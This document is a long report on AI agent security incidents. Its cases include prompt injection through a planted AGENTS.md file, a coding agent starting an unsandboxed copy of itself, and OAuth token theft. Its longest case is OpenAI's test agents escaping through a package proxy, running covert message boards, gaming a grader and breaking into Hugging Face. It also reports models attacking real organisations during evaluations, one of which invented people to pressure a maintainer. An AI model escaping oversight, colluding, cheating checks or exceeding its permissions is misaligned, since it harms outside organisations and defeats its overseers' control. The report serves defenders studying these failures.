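In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that monitoring software on a company's computer had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from a file named AGENTS.md in the user's Downloads folder. Codex and several other agents look for a file with this name when they start and treat its contents as instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, and nobody could establish how it got there.

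Forever suspects that the file comes from the web, because a website can save a file to Downloads without a click. It calls this silent, which is a little strong. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked first. The user must also start an agent in Downloads. Forever found that about half of its customers did so, but if those customers are companies, the share of individual developers who do so is probably much lower.

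The planted file told Codex to register an MCP server in its machine-wide settings. If a developer used Codex on Monday to sort downloaded receipts, the attacker's server could start again on Thursday when the developer opened the company's payroll software. Deleting the file from Downloads on Tuesday would not prevent this, because the settings entry would remain.

Forever ran the file in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex started the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) notes that most of these tests replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Codex's sandbox blocked network access at first, but Codex then started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals turned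 off. KIberblick quotes Forever as saying the model itself wrote the option that turned them off, whereas David says the file told Codex to use it. In either case, the sandbox failed to contain Codex because Codex could start an unconfined copy of itself.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own instruction file. In about half of the tests, the agent changed its settings so that its traffic, including the user's login token, went to the researchers' server. They used the token to act as that user. In about a fifth of cases, they also got code to run in the same session. KIberblick credits the approval prompt with stopping the other half of the attempts, but it also reports that Claude often refused, and the published rates don't separate the two. The rates can't be compared directly with those for Codex because the files and goals differed. Forever sells monitoring for agents, and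 nobody seems to have repeated its measurements.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder. That justifies reading the file, but not letting a file in one folder change the settings for every other project. A vendor could require approval from outside the agent's session for such a change, and refuse to treat the Downloads folder as a trusted project.

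An agent's memory can carry hostile instructions forward in the same way. Cisco found a way to poison Claude Code's memory that affected every project and survived reboots, and Anthropic changed version 2.1.50 in response. Anthropic's engineers expect the problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions, and suggest using classifiers to check that information whenever an agent starts.

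### Are these sandbox escapes?

Many of these cases can be described as ordinary flaws in developer tools. Docker did what its documentation describes, and editors have run project tasks for years. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Manifold Security found a similar problem with an old Git feature. Git's settings can name a program to run, and an agent may trigger it just by using Git to gather information about the project. Downloading a repository through Git doesn't copy those settings, but copying the folder from a shared drive or a zip file does.

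Researchers at NVIDIA showed that a compromised code library could write an AGENTS.md file that made Codex add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI made a similar argument in response, saying that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. This is reasonable, because an attacker whose library runs in the project can already do harm. However, the file also gave the attacker a way to hide the harm from a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary.

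The argument is weaker when the attacker can only supply text. A stranger who opens an issue in a public repository can't edit the project's settings or run a program on a maintainer's computer. If an agent reads the issue and writes a settings file that the editor then runs, the stranger has gained both abilities. The editor's behavior is old, but developers could once assume that a colleague had written the file and that somebody had looked at it. This can fairly be called a sandbox escape, because the sandbox was meant to keep the effects of a deceived agent inside the project.

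The distinction also affects who can repair the flaw. Cursor makes both an editor and an agent, so it could change either. The maker of a command-line agent has no control over the customer's editor or Git extension, so it can only restrict what the agent writes. The number of such programs keeps growing. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, reported in late October that flaws in the browsers built into VS Code and Codex let a single file read a developer's entire disk. Both tools were still unpatched at the time.

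### Protected paths, disposable environments and review

The most direct defense is to make configuration files read-only to the agent. The sandbox would block changes to editor tasks, hooks, Git settings and the agent's own configuration unless a person approved them. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or modifies anything that runs automatically on the host. Developers would rarely have to approve changes to machine-wide settings, because an agent working on one project rarely needs to make them. Changes to project settings would need approval more often. The developer in the earlier example, for instance, would have to approve the file that runs the tests.

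A list of protected paths is also a denylist, and denylists can fail, as Cursor's trouble with Git folders shows. The researchers therefore also recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. The Python extension could still start an interpreter that the agent had altered, but that interpreter would have no more access than the agent.

A disposable environment does this for many tools at once. The project, Git, the package manager and the editor's helpers run in a container or virtual machine that the developer deletes after the task. Anthropic publishes a development container for Claude Code, intended to let the agent work without approval for each action. Deleting the environment also removes any MCP server that an attacker registered inside it. The isolation fails if the developer gives the container access to Docker's socket or shares the home folder with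 it. A stolen login token would also still work after the container was deleted.

Cleaning up a developer's permanent machine is harder. On October 29, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in Cursor's marketplace. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without needing to deceive an agent. Cursor estimated at most 5,000 users were affected. According to the November report on the backdoored extension, updating to a clean version did not remove the settings the malicious one had installed to keep itself running.

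When finished work leaves the disposable environment, it can include a hostile settings file. The developer should review the changes before opening the project in an ordinary editor, starting with any files that can launch a program automatically. Transferring the changes through Git is safer than copying the whole folder, because Git doesn't transfer its local settings. It still transfers editor tasks and agent instructions, so the developer should review those with either method.

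The other 38 files can also do harm, because the developer will presumably run the software they belong to. If the reviewer first runs its tests in a second disposable environment, they may find malicious code before it reaches a computer with real credentials. Cohen and colleagues also suggest recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. Pillar sells software that does this, but even a simple record would help a reviewer notice that an agent asked to correct a spelling mistake had also written a new startup task.

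## Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens between cloud services

Stolen login tokens are more dangerous when they come from a software company that stores them for hundreds of customers. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from one such company, Salesloft, to copy data from its customers' accounts at other cloud services. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that answers visitors on company websites. Customers had connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep sales records and support tickets, and to services such as Google Workspace and Slack.

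### How one service gets access to another

Many of these connections used OAuth, as many remote MCP servers do. If an administrator connects Drift to the company's Salesforce account, Drift sends the administrator's browser to Salesforce with a link that identifies Drift and gives a return address. The documentation for the MCP server of Asana, a project management service, shows a typical link. Such a link also contains a random value, which lets the program that sent it match the reply to its request, and it can name the server the token is for.

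The administrator logs in at Salesforce, with a second factor if the company requires one, so Drift never handles the password. The administrator then consents to the scope Drift requests, such as reading contacts or creating support tickets. Salesforce sends the browser back to Drift with a short-lived code, which Drift exchanges for tokens, usually proving its identity with a client key.

Drift attaches an access token to each request. Access tokens often expire within hours, so Drift also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without anyone logging in again. The connection ends when the refresh token expires or someone revokes it, though some services keep accepting an existing access token until that token expires.

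The Cloud Security Alliance points out that OAuth tokens bypass multi-factor login and last longer than ordinary sessions. An integration that runs overnight needs both properties because nobody is there to type in a code, but they are just as useful to someone who steals the token.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded source code repositories and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens of Drift's customers. Salesloft doesn't explain how they got from GitHub to AWS. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company it hired to investigate, found that they had searched for secrets and taken some, so stolen secrets are a likely route.

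Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Later accounts sometimes mistake this figure for a count of confirmed thefts.

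On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft initially said that the incident had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

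Segmentation seems to have worked inside Salesloft. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the company's main sales application and confirmed that its systems were separate from Drift's. But the attackers had entered the part of the company's systems that held customers' Drift tokens.

### Five days in Cloudflare's support records

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of what the attackers did in its Salesforce account. They first logged in on the evening of August 12 and listed the kinds of records the account held. The next day they retrieved some data from support cases. On August 14 they spent hours counting records, studying how the support team worked and checking how many requests Salesforce would accept.

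After nearly two days without activity, the attackers returned on August 16 to count the support cases again. On August 17 they switched to a different address and exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

The stolen text included contact details and correspondence but no attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some had done so while describing a problem. Its staff searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. They replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse.

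A token for one service can therefore lead to accounts at another. On August 9, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attackers tested a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where the attackers got it, but they may have taken it from another Drift customer's records. Exposed credentials also played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

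### Why the customer's own defenses didn't apply

Normally, Drift's servers send requests directly to Salesforce's servers. During the theft, the attackers sent requests to Salesforce from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. None of this traffic passed through the customer's network, so the customer's firewalls, egress controls, network segmentation and endpoint software could not block it.

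The customer can still monitor such requests through Salesforce's logs. Cloudflare recommends this but concedes that logs of traffic between two outside services can be hard to collect.

The attackers used stolen tokens to send requests without going through the harness of Drift's AI chat agent. They did not use prompt injection, so a model that refused every injected instruction would not have protected the data. An approval prompt in the harness would not have helped either.

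This makes a stolen token harder to contain than a deceived agent. A deceived agent still has to act through its harness, which can block particular tools or destinations. An attacker with the token can send any request, even after the agent is switched off, and only the token's permissions and the service's own checks limit what that request does.

### Asana's MCP server and other customers' data

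A provider's mistake can expose one company's data to another even when nobody has stolen a token. Asana and similar services keep many customers' records in a shared system. For every request, the system must check which customer the user belongs to and withhold other customers' records. Customers can't do this check themselves because it runs on the provider's servers.

Asana released its MCP server on May 1, 2025. On June 4 it discovered a bug that could give a user at one company access to another company's data, and it took the server offline. The security company UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug appears to have existed for about five weeks, since the release. Users could reach only the types of data, such as projects and tasks, that their own permissions covered. SANS's *NewsBites* attributes the exposure to incompletely enforced access controls.

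The exposure affected about 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana said the exposure did not result from a hack, and there was no indication that other customers had viewed the data. It notified companies on June 16, twelve days after finding the bug, and reset all connections, so users had to reconnect by hand.

Asana also asked customers to check what they had obtained from the server and delete any data that wasn't theirs. This is harder when an agent has read the data, because it may have included another company's plans in a summary without anyone noticing. SANS therefore advises customers to review AI-generated summaries and answers as well as the access logs.

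Even a customer that gave its own agents very narrow tokens could have had its data exposed through another customer's request. The MCP server was optional, and Asana notified only companies with at least one user who had used it. A company that left the server off would probably have avoided the exposure, but its agents would have had no access to Asana through MCP.

### "Allow All" at Vercel

In April 2026, a theft much like the one at Salesloft led to a breach at Vercel. The sandbox that AIR later tested was not breached. The intrusion began at Context.ai, whose AI Office Suite let agents act in users' other applications. Trend Micro traces it to a password-stealing malware infection at Context.ai around February.

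Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai detected an intruder in its AWS environment in March and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

Vercel (2026) confirms that the incident started at Context.ai. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and eventually decrypted some customers' environment variables. Neither company explains how a token led to control of the whole Workspace account, but the broad permissions presumably helped.

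Vercel calls the decrypted variables "non-sensitive", which is misleading to anyone who doesn't know the product. It means only that customers had not marked them as sensitive, and they could include API keys and database passwords. Vercel advised customers to replace these keys and passwords before deleting a project, because they would still work elsewhere after the deletion.

Context.ai stresses that Vercel wasn't its customer and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. The criticism of Vercel's settings is fair, but it doesn't excuse Context.ai's loss of the tokens. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications, the administrator might have rejected "Allow All" before there was a token to steal.

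### The token that Salesforce refused

The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried to use a stolen token to access its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that Salesforce refused the connection because it came from an IP address Okta had not approved. This is better evidence than most security advice has, because the same attackers tried the same method and failed. However, it is Okta's own description of the incident, and Okta sells identity products.

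The rule was practical because Drift's traffic came from a known set of addresses, which Salesloft had published before the attack. Okta's staff still had to do considerable work to configure restrictions for both people and programs, and they found that many cloud services don't offer this control.

In October 2025, attackers also stole tokens from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that more than 200 organizations had their tokens exposed. Okta, also a Gainsight customer, says its controls again kept the attackers out.

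The approved addresses have to be specific. Drift ran on AWS, and the attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from an AWS address, so a rule that allowed all of AWS would have let them in. Even a rule that allowed only Drift's servers would fail if the attackers could send their requests from those servers.

Services also differ in when they check the address. According to an Okta support article, Okta checks a user's address at the initial login but not when a program later refreshes a token. An administrator who assumes that every request is checked could overestimate the protection.

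Another option is to bind a token to the program that received it. A method called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) requires the program to prove that it holds a private cryptographic key whenever it uses the token. A thief who has only the token can't use it. But the thieves in this case had entered the environment where Drift kept its tokens, and they might have copied a private key stored there. DPoP would have helped most if Drift had kept the key in hardware or a separate service that didn't allow copying. Salesforce would also have had to support DPoP.

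### Scope, lifetime and revocation

A narrower scope would have reduced the loss at Cloudflare. A chat agent that passes visitors' questions to staff may need to create a support case, but it probably doesn't need to read all the old ones. Such a limit worked in the email theft, where the attackers could read only the Google Workspace accounts that users had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies. Some guidance for agents goes further and recommends a separate token for each task.

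Short token lifetimes offer limited protection. An access token that expires after an hour leaves plenty of time for a three-minute export, and the attackers also had refresh tokens. Replacing the credentials themselves is more effective. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing its integration secrets every week. The attackers' first login and final export were about four and a half days apart, so a weekly replacement on an arbitrary day would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between them. The attackers would still have had the data they took on August 13, and replacement would have achieved little if they could also steal the new credentials from Drift.

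Revoking a stolen token can stop the thief at once, but only after someone notices the theft. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce connections on the day it detected the problem, twelve days after the thefts began and three days after the export from Cloudflare. Cloudflare heard nothing until August 23. An alert for any use of Drift's token from an unfamiliar address could have warned the company on August 12, before it lost any support cases.

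Fully revoking access also took longer than the first announcement suggested. Salesloft later replaced the client keys it managed, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected services with ordinary API keys had to go to each service and revoke the key themselves. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales application as a precaution, although investigators had found no malicious activity there. Sales teams couldn't import records from Salesforce or get up-to-date forecasts until the connection was restored. Companies that can't work without an integration may hesitate to cut it off, so they need to plan in advance how they would manage without it.

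### Connections that nobody needed

Companies were safest when Drift held no token for their systems. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had removed Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

To remove unused connections, a company needs an inventory of them. A list of approved suppliers isn't enough, because employees can authorize connections to products the company never bought, as one did at Vercel with Context.ai. Vercel published the application's identifier and urged Google Workspace administrators to check whether anyone in their organizations had used it.

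## OpenAI's test environment and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. They had escaped from an isolated research environment through a service that supplied them with software packages, and had then collected other people's login tokens from the public internet.

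The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI described the case in a technical report in August. The agents were built on two models, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, an internal research model of similar size, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

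### Separate containers and one shared proxy

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with a command shell, Python and a way to install packages. It controlled network access separately, with rules that varied by task. Some runs could browse the web through a central cache, but ExploitGym runs had no direct internet access.

An agent that writes software still needs code libraries, which normally come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package manager, as a proxy. When a container requested a package, Artifactory supplied a stored copy or fetched one from the public registry. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and said package installation was the only permitted use of the network.

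OpenAI's agents could reach the proxy for as long as they worked. For Vercel Sandbox, Tuttle recommends cutting off this kind of access after setup.

### How the proxy became a way out

The proxy, Artifactory, needed connections to both the sandboxes and the internet. A firewall could block every direct connection from a sandbox to the internet and still leave both of these open. The isolation therefore depended on Artifactory fetching only packages, and only from the registries OpenAI had chosen. Agents found flaws that let them make Artifactory send requests to other addresses and return the replies, which gave them indirect internet access. As in AIR's attack on Vercel Sandbox, the forbidden connection began at an approved server.

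The arrangement failed Lampson's test of transitivity. Artifactory wasn't confined, because it had to reach the internet, and OpenAI's trust in it turned out to be misplaced.

The shared credential created a path between the sandboxes. Many research workloads used the same Artifactory login, and agents could use it to store files as well as download packages. This let an agent in one container leave files that agents in other containers could read, with no software flaw involved. By mid-May, agents were using such files as a message board, at first to ask for missing data and later to share ways of reaching the internet.

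On June 26, agents exploited a flaw that turned the shared login into administrator access to Artifactory. A separate, download-only login for each run would probably have prevented the first message board. It might not have stopped agents from exploiting the flaw, and it would not have stopped Artifactory from fetching outside addresses.

### The alert of June 27

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. Agents first reached the internet through the proxy on May 26, and around that time an internal team observed both the message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, the day after the agents became administrators of Artifactory, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find running services. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognized that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised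 message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reason, but they probably thought the test explained the alert, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan for services. However, the responders had also found that the agents were using a service outside the test to scan.

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and newly added programs that could run commands. They concluded that someone had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaws it knew about and reported the administrator flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8,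 an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt proxy.

The repair removed one flaw, but the new Artifactory still connected the sandboxes to the internet, so another unknown flaw was enough to reopen the path. Many flaws remained, and the release notes for JFrog's later fixes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. An internal team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had described it on June 27, but the information hadn't reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

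Outsiders have examined the earlier warnings less closely than the intrusion itself. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of July 7 to 13. The account of the warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, although it is fairly critical of the company.

### From the proxy to Hugging Face

After losing the shared login, the agents started a second message board on July 8 by writing messages into folder names on Artifactory. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned channel from separate sandboxes between July 7 and 13. If each could both read and write, the channel opened about 1.4 million routes from one sandbox to another (1,200 × 1,199), where the design intended none.

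On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, the only other way out, which the firewall rule did not cover.

The agents were looking for answers to tasks that may not have had any. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

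The compromise of Hugging Face's production systems lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. An agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of these servers to reveal its credentials, and later that day agents used another flaw to run commands on one server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run containers under common management). In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

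Hugging Face's network restrictions in principle kept the compromised servers away from its code repositories. But the agents found a key to the company's private network among the credentials they harvested, used it to enroll an outside machine they controlled, and downloaded the code from there. Elsewhere in the intrusion, a GPT-5.6 agent obtained a server's temporary credentials, but these only allowed it to read information about that server and its workloads. Hugging Face's system refused its requests for anything broader.

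The intrusion didn't improve the agents' test scores. Most already had the correct answers by cheating. They had read that the grader would also check how they found the answers, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face found the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses language models to sort its security alerts and detected the compromise by correlating several signals, none of which was conclusive alone. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the intrusion involved 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters of related activity, and quotes Hugging Face as saying the successful path was "hidden inside the noise".

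Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents' access ended on July 13, two days after they entered production. Those two days included a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' means of access and rebuilt the compromised machines, which according to SANS made up roughly a third of its infrastructure. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The precaution was sensible because the agents had collected keys for cloud accounts, databases and the company's messaging system, and any key left active could have let them back in.

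The investigators wanted language models to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events, but commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The company reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

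OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, which belonged to CyberGym, a related benchmark. Hugging Face's statement that the agents took no user data, which SANS repeats, is therefore too broad. Constellation Research describes the loss more precisely, as five datasets containing solutions to the two benchmarks.

### Four days from disclosure to attribution

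Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It recognized that the intruder was an autonomous system of agents but couldn't identify the model. It guessed that the model was either a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected the news with the agents that had taken over Artifactory two weeks earlier.

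OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, when a monitoring tool detected unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory. Agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems, and this activity triggered the alert, not the activity at Hugging Face. If the agents had left the internal systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the intrusion.

The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from a container to its host machine. Some of these agents, which ran on a different internal model, regained administrator access to Artifactory with key material that earlier agents had left in its cache. Stopping the original agents without also replacing the key would therefore not have been enough.

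On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them during its own response. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. These findings connected the two investigations, 23 days after the June 27 alert. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

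The delays occurred because OpenAI's staff had treated a sandbox without direct internet access as if it had no internet access at all, so an intrusion elsewhere didn't look like something their test could have caused. Security experts who spoke to Axios were surprised that AI labs lacked the controls to detect such behavior as it happened. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, recalls similar breakouts by the company's agents in 2019.

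### A research environment designed for a breach

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. In the permanent redesign, OpenAI assumes that any single workload, service or computer could be compromised, including through flaws nobody knows about yet. It now applies this principle, known as assume breach, to its own models.

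High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. This helps prevent escapes through a shared kernel, like the one on July 19. It would not have closed the route through the proxy, which was still available on July 9 to an agent that had already taken over a virtual machine.

Two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, address that route more directly. Both restrict internal as well as external destinations, so a sandbox can't freely reach other systems through a neighboring service. The cluster layer should still apply after an agent has defeated the sandbox layer.

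The benefit of the second layer depends on whether the two layers fail independently. Suppose an intruder can get past each layer in 1 of 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, the intruder gets past both in 1 of 10,000 attempts. If the intruder can also take over the system that configures both layers in 1 of 500 attempts, the intruder gets past both in about 21 of 10,000, and a third layer configured by the same system would hardly help.

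On July 19, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which accept outside traffic and pass it to internal machines. This changed the boundary that was supposed to contain the agents and may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. In the new design, gateways and separate firewalls enforce the network rules, and further controls are meant to keep workloads and compromised services from changing those rules or opening new routes.

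OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. It bars high-risk workloads from direct internet access and from indirect access, which it calls "transitive". These workloads may use a cached internet service when a task needs it, and other research workloads may get live web pages through the same service case by case.

In May, agents in an unrelated experiment used OpenAI's web cache to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay to other websites. A cache that only returns stored pages gives an agent little opportunity to send anything out, but one that fetches live pages is another program connected to both the agent's environment and the internet.

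OpenAI acknowledged in July that its stricter controls slowed research, and in late August some workloads were still waiting for upgrades before they could resume. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, was on hold. OpenAI plans to have its own models continuously attack the new environment. Its August report describes the controls but gives no results from such tests, so it is better evidence that the design is logical than that it withstands attacks.

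### An open path at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations.

All six took place in or through a test environment at Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations for AI laboratories. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude didn't have to defeat any isolation, and it got into the organizations' systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

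In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognized that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

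The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed them either. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a review that only samples the records can miss severe cases.

The same misconfiguration affected other laboratories. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had exploited a real website from Irregular's environment, also after a fictional target's name matched a real domain. Meta acknowledged a case the next day. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service.

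In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned Meta's sandboxing. Irregular told Reuters that the case involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack, according to The News. Irregular is probably right about the technique, but the other company was still broken into. Three laboratories had relied on one supplier's network settings, so a single mistake exposed outsiders to models from all three.

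Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the model to behave as intended. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the model's behavior, including its willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

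It now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation and check that the task has a solution. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to have a connection, but a model that was told it had no access may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

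### Kimi K3 and the answer on GitHub

Moonshot's case was milder. Frontier Security was testing the Chinese laboratory's Kimi K3 in an environment that the UK AI Security Institute developed. Drawing on Reuters, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the model bypassed the sandbox. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* adds that the model found the solution to its task on GitHub and didn't attack anyone.

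*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over the model's behavior and how the test environment had been set up. If the sandbox had a usable internet connection, the model found a gap but didn't have to create one, so "escaped" may be the wrong word. Frontier's lesson, that a capable agent will find any path that exists, applies either way.

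### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models in these tests, which used simulated company networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations, or otherwise outside the test's limits.

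Nine of those runs appear to have involved Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model (about 21%), and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (about 3%). These rates aren't a fair comparison of the models. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and some agents reused accounts and material that earlier ones had left on GitHub. OpenAI reports that its model used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. AISI's machines kept the runs separate, but agents could still reach what other runs had left on the internet, much as OpenAI's containers were separate except through Artifactory.

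In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

No agent escaped AISI's sandbox or attacked its internal systems. The virtual machines protected AISI from the agents, but not people on the internet, whom the agents could reach through the permitted connection. The behavior began on July 25. AISI's monitoring raised an alert on July 28, when an agent sent data through Tor, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

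### Was it only a cyber test?

OpenAI's test conditions made trouble more likely than in an ordinary deployment. OpenAI instructed agents to exploit software, gave some of them far more computing effort than customers can buy, included tasks that may be impossible, and left out the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the harness and standing instructions of its ChatGPT product. In some of these preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

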